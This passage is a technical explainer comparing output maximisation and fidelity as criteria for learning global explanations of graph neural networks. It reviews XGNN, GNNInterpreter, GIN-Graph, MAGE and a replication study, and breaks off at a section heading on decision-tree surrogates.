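# Maximising fidelity versus maximising model output when learning global explanations of neural networks

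## Global explanations and the two scores used to choose them

Neural networks classify inputs well without showing how they reach their answers. Explainability research tries to recover the reasons after training, and much of it explains one answer at a time, such as why a network labelled a particular molecule as toxic. A global explanation covers a whole class. In this example, it would describe what makes the network label molecules as toxic in general.

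An explanation method needs a score for choosing among the many possible descriptions, and researchers use two. Some methods score a description by how high its matching inputs push the network's output for the class. Others score it by how well it reproduces the network's predictions on a body of data, which is called fidelity. The two scores can lead to different explanations for the same network. The disagreement is most explicit for graph neural networks, which classify molecules, social networks and other data made of connected parts, but the same choice arises for image classifiers and language models.

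### Class scores and class probabilities

A classifier computes one number per class for every input. This number is the class score, written $S_c$ for class $c$; many papers call it the logit. It can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest score, which is also the class with the highest probability. But a method that maximises a class's score may not maximise its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. For example, if three classes have scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.91. Lowering the other two scores to −3 raises that probability to 0.998, although the first class's score is still 4.

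In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that an image classifier rates highly. They maximised the class score because a search that maximises the probability can succeed by suppressing the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less striking. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows the same effect with an elephant picture whose three top classes are all kinds of elephant. For such similar classes, maps of the pixels that count for or against each class tend to look alike when computed from the scores. They tend to look rather different when computed from the probabilities, because each class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores.

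A high class score does not settle the network's answer, though. A score of 12 wins only if every other class scores lower.

### How a graph neural network works

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features, and a graph neural network (GNN) updates that list layer by layer with information from the node's neighbours. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a layer with three operations, which amount to:

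$$h_u^{l+1} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_u^l,\ \mathrm{AGG}_{v \in N(u)}\ \mathrm{MSG}(h_u^l, h_v^l)\big)$$

Here $h_u^l$ is the list of numbers for node $u$ at layer $l$, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. MSG computes a message from each neighbour, AGG combines the messages, and UPD merges the result with the node's current numbers. Neighbours have no natural order, so AGG has to be a function that gives the same result in any order, such as a sum, mean or maximum.

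After one layer, a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after two they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. The output of a GNN with $n$ layers for a given node therefore depends only on the part of the graph within $n$ steps of that node. This also limits the size of the pattern that a correct explanation of the node's label can contain.

In node classification, the network applies one shared classifier to the final numbers of each node. A standard example is predicting the function of each protein in a network of proteins. In graph classification, the network first pools the final numbers of all nodes into a single list, then classifies that list. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes test datasets for both tasks. BA-Shapes is an artificial node classification dataset in which five-node patterns shaped like a house are attached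 to a randomly grown graph. A node's label depends on whether it is in the random part or at a particular place in a house. MUTAG is a graph classification dataset of real molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Carbon rings and NO₂ groups are known to be able to cause such mutations. A motif is a small pattern of connected nodes that recurs in this way, such as the house or the NO₂ group.

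### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for the network's answer on one input. For a GNN, it is typically a subgraph, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule that account for the answer. A global explanation accounts for a class across all inputs. Yuan and colleagues call the two kinds instance-level and model-level, and see drawbacks in both. Local explanations point to real inputs and are easy to follow, but an expert has to inspect many of them before learning anything general. Global explanations take less inspection, but the patterns they show may not exist in the real world.

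Papers do not use the terms "local" and "global" consistently. *GIN-Graph* (2025) uses both for explanations of the whole model. There, a "local" explanation is a small pattern such as NO₂, and a "global" one is a large graph that resembles a complete input.

### What a global explanation looks like

The oldest form is a constructed example. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image $I$ that solves

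$$\arg\max_I\ S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. They started from a blank image, held the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the score. The image that comes out belongs to no dataset and stands for the class as a whole. The same paper also contains a local method, which takes one photograph and ranks its pixels by how strongly a small change in each would move the score. On graphs the pixel-by-pixel search breaks down, since an edge is either there or not and nothing lies in between, so methods such as XGNN and GNNInterpreter generate graphs by other means.

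Logical rules are a second form of global explanation. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) uses class expressions, which are formulas that pick out a set of nodes by their types and connections. For example, B ⊓ ∃to.A picks out every node that is of type B and (⊓) has an edge to at least one node of type A (∃to.A).

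Rules can express more than example graphs can. Suppose an account in a financial network counts as fraudulent if it sends money to at least two accounts, each either business or personal, that in turn pay a known criminal. A sufficiently rich logic can state this in one line, but no single example graph can express "at least two" or "either, or". The logic that Köhler and Heindorf implemented handles only "and" and "at least one"; they left the richer one for later. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards ordinary language. It produces one rule per class by joining several smaller rules with "or", and the conditions can concern a node's features, its number of edges, or the share of its neighbours that the network puts in a given class.

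The remaining form is a surrogate, a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, trained to copy the network's answers. Many surrogates are local, fitted only to inputs near a particular one. A global surrogate has to copy the network on all inputs, which is harder. GLGExplainer fits a surrogate to a GNN and then condenses it into a logical formula. When Armgaan and colleagues tried it on eight datasets, it returned no formula on three of them.

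These forms overlap. A constructed graph becomes a rule if one reads it as "the input contains this subgraph", and Armgaan and colleagues used this reading to put graph-generating methods on the same scale as their own. It works poorly when node features are continuous measurements, because two subgraphs are then almost never identical and the rule matches almost no inputs. Still, it allows one definition for everything that follows, in which an explanation $e$ for class $c$ is something that any given input either satisfies or does not.

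### The two scores

The output score of $e$ is the class score that the network computes on inputs built to satisfy $e$. In a form close to that of Köhler and Heindorf:

$$\mathrm{Output}(e) = \mathrm{aggr}_{x \in X(e)}\ S_c(x)$$

$X(e)$ is a set of such inputs, and "aggr" is either the average or the maximum. A set is needed because an expression specifies only part of an input. For example, A ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.A) holds whether the path from A through B ends at a new node of type A or returns to its starting node. Köhler and Heindorf therefore generate many random graphs per expression. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the expression's length, so that a long expression is not chosen for a small gain in score. For a constructed image, the set has a single member, and the formula reduces to the class score of that image.

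The choice of aggregation matters because the average is high only if most of the inputs that the rule permits score well. A single high-scoring input is enough to make the maximum high, and the other inputs could belong to a different class.

Fidelity needs data. Take $N$ inputs, preferably ones that played no part in training the network or in finding the explanation. Use $e$ as a yes/no classifier that assigns class $c$ to every input that satisfies it, and count how often its verdict matches the network's:

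$$\mathrm{Fidelity}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[e(x_i) = \hat{y}(x_i)\big]$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is 1 if the input satisfies $e$, $\hat{y}(x_i)$ is 1 if the network assigns it to $c$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two are equal. They can differ in only two ways. Either the input satisfies $e$ and the network puts it in another class (wrongly covered), or the network puts it in $c$ and it fails $e$ (missed). Hence

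$$\mathrm{Fidelity}(e) = 1 - \text{share wrongly covered} - \text{share missed}$$

Coverage is the share of the inputs the network assigns to class $c$ that satisfy $e$. Some papers call it recall, a term from information retrieval.

In an invented example, the network assigns 200 of 1,000 nodes to class $c$. A rule matches 180 nodes, of which 150 are among the 200. It wrongly covers 30 nodes (3%) and misses 50 (5%), so its fidelity is 92% and its coverage 75%. A rule that matches nothing wrongly covers no nodes and misses 200, so its fidelity is 80%. If the class made up only 2% of the data, the empty rule's fidelity would be 98%. A reader therefore learns very little from fidelity alone when the class is rare, and Armgaan and colleagues usefully also report coverage and precision (the share of matched nodes that the network assigns to the class, here 150 of 180).

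The output score uses the size of $S_c$ on program-generated inputs, while fidelity uses only the network's final yes-or-no prediction on inputs from a dataset.

### Masking fidelity

Papers on GNNs use the word "fidelity" for something else as well, and more often than not it is the something else they mean. The usual pair of measures, written Fid+ and Fid−, belongs to local explanations. An explainer marks the important part of each graph $G_i$ with a mask $m_i$. In the version of Yuan and colleagues that works with probabilities,

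$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\big]$$

where $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ is the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, $G_i^{1-m_i}$ is the graph without the marked part, and $G_i^{m_i}$ is the marked part alone. Say the network gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. Without its NO₂ group the probability is 0.30, and the group alone gets 0.90. The contributions are then 0.65 to Fid+ (high is good: the group was necessary) and 0.05 to Fid− (low is good: the group was nearly sufficient). Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, also list the difference Fid+ − Fid− as a combined measure.

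"Masking fidelity" is a clearer name for all of these, because they measure how the network's answer changes when the input is altered. Fidelity as defined earlier measures whether a rule predicts the network's answer on intact inputs. A high score on one does not imply a high score on the other. Each molecule could have an excellent mask even if no common rule links the masks. A rule could also predict every answer correctly from a feature that only occurs alongside what the network uses, and deleting the rule's feature would not change the answer.

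One problem with masking is that a graph with pieces missing may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Zheng and colleagues point out that the NO₂ group in MUTAG has two edges, far fewer than a whole molecule. The network never learned to classify such small fragments. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a GNN's internal representation of fragments from toxic molecules was closer to its representation of non-toxic molecules than of toxic ones. On one artificial dataset, randomly chosen edges had the best masking fidelity of all the explanations they compared.

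"Removing an edge" can mean either deleting the edge or keeping it but silencing its message. If a node averages messages from three neighbours, each message has weight 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, while silencing their messages leaves it at 1/3. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ranked edges using each kind of removal, then scored both rankings both ways. In 10 of 11 cases involving network types where the two removals can differ, the comparison between the rankings depended on which kind of removal was used for scoring.

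Whether a paper deals with local or global explanations also does not show which of the two fidelities it uses, so readers have to check the formula. For example, *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) applies Fid+ and Fid− to explanations of whole classes.

### Fidelity to the network, accuracy about the world

Both the output score and fidelity concern the network, which may be wrong about its subject. Armgaan and colleagues ran into a neat case on Questions, a dataset of users of a question-and-answer site. Active users there connect mostly to other active users, and so do inactive ones. Yet the rule that their method found for the inactive class had inactive users connecting to inactive users, which is false of the data, and the explanations for this dataset still had a fidelity of 0.92. When they drew the neighbourhoods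 of inactive users with the network's predictions in place of the true labels, the puzzle went away: the network was labelling the neighbours as inactive too. The rule was a correct description of a mistaken network. (They suspect that the imbalance between the two classes led the network to this shortcut, which is plausible, though they did not test it.)

Amara and colleagues distinguish model-focused explanations, which should match what drives the network, from phenomenon-focused ones, which should match what people know about the subject. A chemist looking for the cause of mutagenicity needs a phenomenon-focused explanation, and high fidelity does not guarantee one. Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation can closely mimic a network's predictions without reflecting the process that produced the data.

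Artificial datasets let researchers measure the match with the phenomenon directly, because the datasets' makers know which motif determines the label. To compute what they call explanation accuracy, Köhler and Heindorf match a class expression to the planted motif and calculate $tp/(tp+fp+fn)$, where $tp$ is the number of motif nodes the expression accounts for, $fn$ is the number it omits, and $fp$ is the number of parts of the expression that fit nowhere in the motif. On the five-node house, B ⊓ ∃to.A accounts for two nodes and omits three, for an accuracy of 0.4. This score describes the network only if the network uses the motif, and Yuan and colleagues caution that a trained GNN may not have captured the relationship the dataset's makers intended.

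## The case for maximising the model's output

Researchers who maximise the output reason that the input with the highest score for a class shows most clearly what the network responds to when it chooses that class. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) makes this case for graph networks. To learn what leads a network to choose a class, a person could collect every graph the network puts there and look for what the graphs share. In the paper's illustration, four graphs from the third class all contain a triangle made of a red, a yellow and a blue node. This approach is hardly practical for thousands of graphs, and local explanations have the same drawback. A graph built to get the highest possible probability for the class may show the triangle straight away, with little else around it. Yuan and colleagues concede that such explanations are less precise than local ones.

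Wang and Shen (2022) also argue in *GNNInterpreter* that maximising the output can reveal a network's default answer. Some two-class networks choose class A unless they find enough evidence for class B. A local explainer will still mark some part of a graph as the reason for an A answer, although no part of the graph led to it. But if a graph generated to maximise the output for class A has no particular pattern and still gets a probability of 1, then the network doesn't need a pattern to choose A.

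### From images to graphs

The idea comes from image networks, where researchers call it activation maximisation or input optimisation. The earliest example Yuan and colleagues cite is from 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues searched for high-scoring images four years later.

The method has two other problems on graphs besides the discrete edges mentioned earlier. First, an abstract image can still contain recognisable shapes, but an abstract graph is hard to draw and means little to anyone. Second, many of the generated graphs break the rules of their domain. For example, a carbon atom forms at most four bonds, but a gradient search can add a fifth.

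### Building a graph edge by edge

XGNN's answer is to train a second network, the generator, to build the graph. For a trained classifier $f$ and a class $c$, the goal is

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P(f(G) = c)$$

so XGNN maximises the class probability, where Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones.

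Each run starts from a single node, for example a carbon atom. At every step the generator adds one edge by choosing two nodes to connect. It picks the first from the graph built so far, then picks the second from either the rest of the graph or a list of allowed types of new node (seven kinds of atom for MUTAG). The generator is itself a small GNN that computes features for all the nodes, turns them into probabilities for each choice, and samples from them.

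The reward for step $t$ has three parts:

$$R_t = \Big(p_{t+1} - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p^{(i)} - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{t,r}$$

In the first part, $p_{t+1}$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ on the enlarged graph and $\ell$ is the number of classes. Subtracting $1/\ell$ makes this part positive only when the probability is higher than an even split between the classes would give. The second part comes from rollouts. The generator completes the graph $m$ times from the current state ($m$ was 10), and $p^{(i)}$ is the probability for the $i$-th completed graph. The third part is negative if the graph breaks a rule, such as having two edges between the same pair of nodes, more nodes than the set maximum, or more bonds on an atom than its chemistry allows. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third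 parts count.

Rollouts matter for patterns that raise the class probability only once they are complete. A ring of six atoms, for example, is just a chain until the last edge closes it. Suppose there are two classes, the enlarged graph has a probability of 0.4, and the ten completed graphs average 0.8. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no broken rules, the reward is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the generator keeps the edge even though the enlarged graph scores badly on its own. When the reward is negative, XGNN discards the new edge and tries again from the previous graph.

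Apart from the rules and the list of node types, XGNN needs nothing but the classifier. It never looks at the training data.

### What XGNN found

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on a case with a known answer, the artificial dataset Is_Acyclic. One class contains graphs with cycles, such as grids and wheels, and the other contains graphs without cycles, such as stars and trees. Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.978. Every graph XGNN built for the cyclic class contained a cycle, and none of those for the acyclic class did. With a limit of three nodes, the best cyclic graph reached a probability of only 0.7544, but no three-node graph scores higher. Larger limits gave higher probabilities. The generated graphs were also much smaller than those in the dataset, which average 28 nodes and 30 edges.

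Yuan and colleagues conclude that the classifier very likely works by detecting cycles. The pictures fit that conclusion, but a classifier using a simpler rule, comparing the number of edges with the number of nodes, could yield the same pictures. XGNN only builds connected graphs, and a connected graph without cycles always has exactly one edge fewer than it has nodes. A graph made of a triangle and several separate chains would distinguish the two explanations, but XGNN cannot build such a graph.

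The MUTAG classifier had an accuracy of 0.963. Starting from a carbon atom, XGNN built graphs for the mutagenic class in which carbon rings and NO₂ groups were common, which agrees with the chemistry. Chlorine was common in the graphs for the non-mutagenic class, and the combination of chlorine, bromine and fluorine always led to a non-mutagenic prediction. A reader might naturally conclude that chlorine makes this network more likely to predict that a molecule is non-mutagenic.

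Yuan and colleagues then used XGNN to generate mutagenic graphs of up to five nodes from different starting atoms. It found high-probability graphs from every starting atom, and some of them contained chlorine. The researchers note the contradiction and suggest that, if molecules with chlorine should be non-mutagenic, the classifier may have learned this badly and might improve with more training on such molecules. They did not retrain the classifier to test this.

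A less favourable reading is that the chlorine result was never a general rule. A high-scoring graph shows a combination of atoms and bonds that together produce a high score, but a reader cannot tell which of them are responsible or how they would affect the score in a different molecule. Testing whether chlorine goes with non-mutagenic predictions would require counting the model's predictions on molecules that contain chlorine. This would measure fidelity, which the paper does not do.

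### Replacing hand-written rules

Wang and Shen share XGNN's aim but object to the means. Somebody has to write the chemical rules, and for many subjects nobody can write them down. XGNN also can't handle features on edges or continuous features on nodes, and it explains one opaque network by training another. GNNInterpreter drops the generator network and adjusts the graph directly, as in the image work. Its objective is

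$$\max_G\ \ \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the class score. The embedding $\psi(G)$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in class $c$. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The second term replaces the rules. Wang and Shen accept that the highest-scoring graph may be unlike anything in the data, and that such a graph may reveal little about how the network treats real inputs. When they dropped the term in their own test, the mutagenic explanation had a higher class score but no NO₂. They set the term's weight, $\mu$, to 10 for MUTAG and 1 elsewhere. Since a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the term can shift the objective by at most 20 on MUTAG and 2 elsewhere, while the class score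 has no upper limit.

To use gradients, GNNInterpreter replaces each yes-or-no edge with a probability. Every pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ gets an adjustable number $\omega_{ij}$, and the edge exists with probability $\theta_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(\omega_{ij})$, where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The method then draws soft edges:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right)$$

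where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.2. Take an edge with $\omega_{ij} = 0$, which exists half the time. If $\epsilon$ is 0.7, the soft edge is about 0.99, and if $\epsilon$ is 0.3, it is about 0.01. Most draws thus land close to a real yes or no, yet the formula is smooth, so a small change in $\omega_{ij}$ has a measurable effect on the class score. Node and edge types get the same treatment. The method averages ten such draws, moves all the adjustable numbers in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. At the end it samples ordinary graphs from the learned probabilities.

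Penalties aid the search and keep the result readable. Two of them hold the $\omega_{ij}$ near zero, because the sigmoid flattens out at extreme values and stalls the search. A budget penalty grows once the expected number of edges exceeds a limit $B$. A connectivity term encourages edges that share a node to have similar probabilities, which helps keep the graph connected.

GNNInterpreter can be used without a chemist, but its penalty weights need tuning. Wang and Shen chose them by trying many combinations for each class, and the weight on the budget penalty ranges from 1 for one class to 10,000 for another.

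### Five NO₂ groups

Wang and Shen's main comparison of GNNInterpreter with XGNN uses MUTAG. They generated 1,000 explanation graphs per class and averaged the classifier's probability for the intended class. GNNInterpreter averaged 1.000 for both classes, while XGNN averaged 0.986 for the mutagenic class and 0.991 for the non-mutagenic class. GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class, and XGNN took 128.

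The displayed graph for the mutagenic class contains five NO₂ groups, while XGNN's graph, which Wang and Shen call less accurate, contains one. The graph for the non-mutagenic class contains no oxygen. They saw similar repetition on Cyclicity, an artificial dataset of graphs with red and green edges. Its classes are graphs with an all-red cycle, graphs with an all-green cycle, and the rest. The explanations for the red and green classes contained several cycles of the right colour. Wang and Shen infer that the network becomes more confident as a graph contains more copies of a feature.

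That inference is about the network, and they tested it for MUTAG. They took 1,000 small random graphs and attached five groups of three nodes to each, varying the number of NO₂ groups from zero to five. The average probability of the mutagenic class rose from 0.02 with no NO₂ group to 0.03 with one, 0.08 with two, 0.24 with three, 0.60 with four and 0.93 with five. The random graphs are not molecules, so the exact figures may not hold for real ones, but the trend is clear. This is the paper's best evidence that a maximised graph can reveal something the network uses.

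The explanation graph is less informative than the test, however. Its five groups show that NO₂ raises the score, but not that one or two groups barely matter on these graphs or that the answer usually flips when the fourth is added. The number of copies also depends partly on how large a graph the budget penalty allows. Wang and Shen introduced that penalty because repeated patterns would otherwise make the graph grow without limit. Five groups take up 15 atoms, and the average MUTAG molecule has about 18.

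The default-answer argument is sound here. Without NO₂, the network nearly always predicted "non-mutagenic", and a separate set of random graphs got an average probability of 0.932 for that class. The featureless explanation for that class was therefore correct. But a user who saw only that graph could easily mistake an accidental detail for a reason, and its perfect probability is only slightly higher than the average for random graphs.

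Maximised graphs can also expose mistakes that a classifier makes despite high accuracy. In the ColorConsistency dataset, each edge of a "consistent" graph has the colour made by mixing the colours of its two nodes. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.9963, yet GNNInterpreter's graph for the consistent class contained edges of the wrong colour, so a few wrong edges evidently don't prevent a "consistent" answer. In a follow-up on another dataset, the network misclassified most look-alikes of a motif called House-X. Fidelity scores on ordinary data would not have shown these mistakes, because such graphs are rare there. I think this is a strong argument for output maximisation when the goal is to find errors.

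### Grading a search by what it searches for

Wang and Shen compare GNNInterpreter with XGNN by how confidently the classifier assigns each method's graphs to the intended class. Both methods aim for high confidence, which Wang and Shen give as their reason for choosing this measure. GNNInterpreter's score of 1.000 against XGNN's 0.986 therefore shows that it is the better optimiser on this network, but not whether its graphs are better explanations.

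Wang and Shen defend maximising the model's output because nobody knows the correct global explanation of a trained network, so there is nothing to compare a generated graph with. The class probability comes from the network itself, and they argue that if it is close to 1, the graph must contain the features that the network detects. This is true in the narrow sense that something in the graph produces the high probability. But it is equally true of a meaningless graph with a probability near 1, so the measure cannot separate good explanations from bad ones once several methods score close to 1.

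### Do the results repeat?

Wang and Shen also tried XGNN on Is_Acyclic, and it failed. They trained their own classifier, which had an accuracy of 1.000, and tuned XGNN at length. XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes for either class. The average probability for the cyclic class was 0.076, below the 0.143 for random graphs.

This failure counts against XGNN's reliability, but less than it may seem to, because the classifier was not the original one. The original release included the classifier's weights but not the code needed to load them. The rollback rule may explain why the graphs for the cyclic class stayed small. If the classifier gives every small graph a low probability of being cyclic, nearly every reward is negative and XGNN keeps discarding the edges it adds. The rule does not explain why the graphs for the acyclic class stayed just as small.

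Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, published a replication of GNNInterpreter in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, using Wang and Shen's code with one important change. Wang and Shen had calculated their probabilities from 1,000 graphs drawn from a single trained run. Vasilcoiu and colleagues noticed that the outcome depended heavily on the random starting values, so they trained 100 runs per class and averaged over all of them. They called a run good if its graphs had an average probability of at least 0.9 for the intended class.

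| Dataset | Class | Original probability | Replication, average of 100 runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.999 | 100% |
| MUTAG | Non-mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.943 | 87% |
| Cyclicity | Red cycle | 1.000 | 0.926 | 84% |
| Cyclicity | Green cycle | 1.000 | 0.665 | 22% |
| Cyclicity | Neither | 1.000 | 0.525 | 37% |
| Motif | House | 0.918 | 0.787 | 41% |
| Motif | House-X | 0.999 | 0.276 | 11% |
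| Motif | Complete-4 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 6% |
| Motif | Complete-5 | 0.998 | 0.131 | 7% |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.742 | 0.222 | 0% |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.989 | 0.840 | 45% |
| Shape | Grid | 0.996 | 0.782 | 2% |
| Shape | Star | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

Motif and Shape are artificial datasets in which a planted pattern or the overall shape determines the class. Complete-4, for instance, is a set of four nodes that are all joined to each other. For most classes, the best of the 100 runs came close to the original figure. A user with enough patience could therefore reach Wang and Shen's probabilities by running the method again and again, which eats into its advantage in speed. (Vasilcoiu and colleagues did confirm that a single run is far faster than XGNN: 0.79 seconds against 38.83 on MUTAG.)

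The failures were mostly in small graphs. Adding or removing a single edge can create or destroy a cycle, and the classifier's output can jump from 1 to 0 when a small graph loses one edge. GNNInterpreter treats edges as continuous, but at such a jump its search has no gradient to follow.

MUTAG matters more for the argument, because the optimisation nearly always succeeded there. The probabilities were as high as in the original paper, but the graphs did not look like the molecules in the dataset. Those for the mutagenic class did not look like the original explanation either. XGNN did about as well, with probabilities of 0.987 and 0.999. In their conference slides, Vasilcoiu and colleagues list as a main lesson that good scores don't always mean faithful or realistic graphs.

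They also ran GNNExplainer, a local method, on MUTAG, and it returned carbon rings and, for the mutagenic class, an NO₂ group. They judged these explanations more faithful and realistic than GNNInterpreter's. The comparison of realism is unfair, since GNNExplainer selects its edges from an actual molecule.

Setting $\mu$ to zero, which removes the similarity term, left the explanation graphs unchanged for 19 of 20 random starts on MUTAG. This is hard to reconcile with the importance Wang and Shen give the term. When Vasilcoiu and colleagues wanted to repeat the House-X follow-up, their own graphs for the class had a probability of 1 but were too large and tangled to read a rule from, so a high score evidently does not guarantee the small, readable explanation that supporters promise.

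Vasilcoiu and colleagues confirmed GNNInterpreter's speed and partly confirmed that it handles different kinds of features. They rejected the claims that its explanations represent the classes better than XGNN's and that they are faithful and realistic without knowledge of the subject. The second claim held only on a dataset they had added themselves, of large graphs built from Reddit discussions, and even there the explanation was informative for only one of the two classes. For the other class, GNNInterpreter's graphs looked almost random and had a probability of 0.989, the same as random graphs.

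The method may not account for the whole gap. The replicators' retrained MUTAG classifiers had an average accuracy of 0.72, against 0.95 in the original paper, whose printed settings also differ from those in the published code. But *GIN-Graph* reports similar trouble after trying 1,000 combinations of settings, with no valid explanation for several Motif and Cyclicity classes.

### Making the graphs realistic

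The two successors still aim for a high class probability but focus on making the graphs resemble the data. GIN-Graph first shows that GNNInterpreter's objective isn't enough. It presents two graphs for the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG that a chemist would learn nothing from, although both have probabilities of nearly 100% and cosine similarities above 0.9. In one, almost every node is joined to every other, and the other is close to a single long chain.

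GIN-Graph's remedy is a generator with an opponent. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated graphs from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it while also getting the classifier to choose the intended class. To grade the results, GIN-Graph combines three quantities:

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}, \qquad d = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity to the class's embedding, $p$ is the class probability, and $d$ measures how typical the number of edges per node, $x$, is of the class. Within the class, $x$ has mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, which are 1.12 and 0.044 for the non-mutagenic class. A chain of 18 atoms has 17 edges, so $x$ is 0.94, about four standard deviations below the mean, and $d$ is about 0.0003. Even with a probability of 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the chain's grade is only 0.07.

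By this measure GIN-Graph does better than GNNInterpreter on nearly every class, often by a wide margin. For the House motif, its ten best graphs average 0.970, against 0.119 for GNNInterpreter's. The measure is still partly circular, because GIN-Graph's training rewards a high probability and a close resemblance to real graphs, and the grade measures much the same things. The grades also sometimes conflict with the paper's own judgement. GIN-Graph describes its graphs for two of the Cyclicity classes as acceptable, yet the ten best for each have average grades of 0.007 and 0.004. For MUTAG, neither method's graphs showed that both NO₂ and NH₂ groups are strong evidence of mutagenicity.

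In a side experiment on the Motif dataset, GIN-Graph found that the classifier recognised between 99.1% and 100% of the graphs in each class that contains a motif. After the motifs were removed, it assigned at most 0.17% of the graphs to those classes. The motifs clearly determine the classification, yet GIN-Graph concludes that they are not the subgraphs with the highest probability. The embeddings of motifs alone lie far from those of whole graphs. For this classifier, then, a method that perfectly maximised the model's output would miss the motifs that determine its classifications on the data.

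*MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024) deals only with molecules and builds them from whole pieces. It first cuts the molecules of a dataset into motifs such as rings. For each molecule, it then finds a weighted mix of its motifs for which the classifier gives the same answer as for the whole molecule. This step rewards agreement with the network's answers on real data, so it is closer to fidelity than to output maximisation. A motif scores highly for a class if it has large weights in molecules to which the network gives a high probability for that class. A generator then learns to assemble the high-scoring motifs into molecules, and where they fit together in several ways, it chooses the one with the highest class probability.

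Yu and Gao also tried a variant that chooses motifs by output alone. It feeds each motif to the classifier on its own and keeps those with a class probability above 0.9. The full method, which chooses motifs by agreement with the network, got higher final probabilities for 11 of the 12 classes they tested. Yu and Gao claim it did so for all 12, but in their own figures the variant scored higher on one class of the AIDS dataset. Although the margins are mostly around 0.01, it is curious that choosing motifs by agreement raised the output more than choosing them by output.

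Yu and Gao report average class probability and validity, which is the share of generated graphs that are chemically possible molecules. All of MAGE's graphs were valid, as expected, since it joins valid pieces. On PTC_MR, another dataset of molecules, GNNInterpreter's graphs had an average probability of 0.94, but only about 7% were possible molecules. XGNN's graphs had an average probability of 0.98, and 45% were valid. The classifiers gave confident answers about molecules that cannot exist, and all three methods would have looked excellent if compared by class probability alone. Measuring validity exposes that failure, but a possible molecule may still be rare or absent in the data, and neither measure shows how many of the molecules that the network puts in a class contain the explanation's pattern.

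## The case for maximising fidelity

Researchers who maximise fidelity start from the inputs that the network puts in a class, and they want an explanation that accounts for all of them. Armgaan and colleagues write this aim as an equivalence. For class $c$ they look for a formula $f_c$ such that, for every node $v$ in the training data,

$$\Phi(v) = c \iff f_c(v) = \text{true}$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the class that the network gives the node. Read from left to right, the formula has to cover every node in the class, so it can't leave out a reason just because the reason is uncommon. Read from right to left, anyone who finds that a node satisfies the formula can conclude that the network puts it in $c$. A readable formula rarely manages this for every input, so the methods settle for the highest fidelity they can reach.

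The second direction matches a definition in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* (Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, 2022), which calls a model comprehensible if a user understands it well enough to apply it by hand to new data. This standard is demanding, but it makes explanations testable. If an explanation is a rule that predicts the network's answers, a researcher can count how often it is wrong on new inputs. A single high-scoring graph gives no prediction for other inputs unless somebody first turns it into a rule.

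### Copying a network with a decision tree

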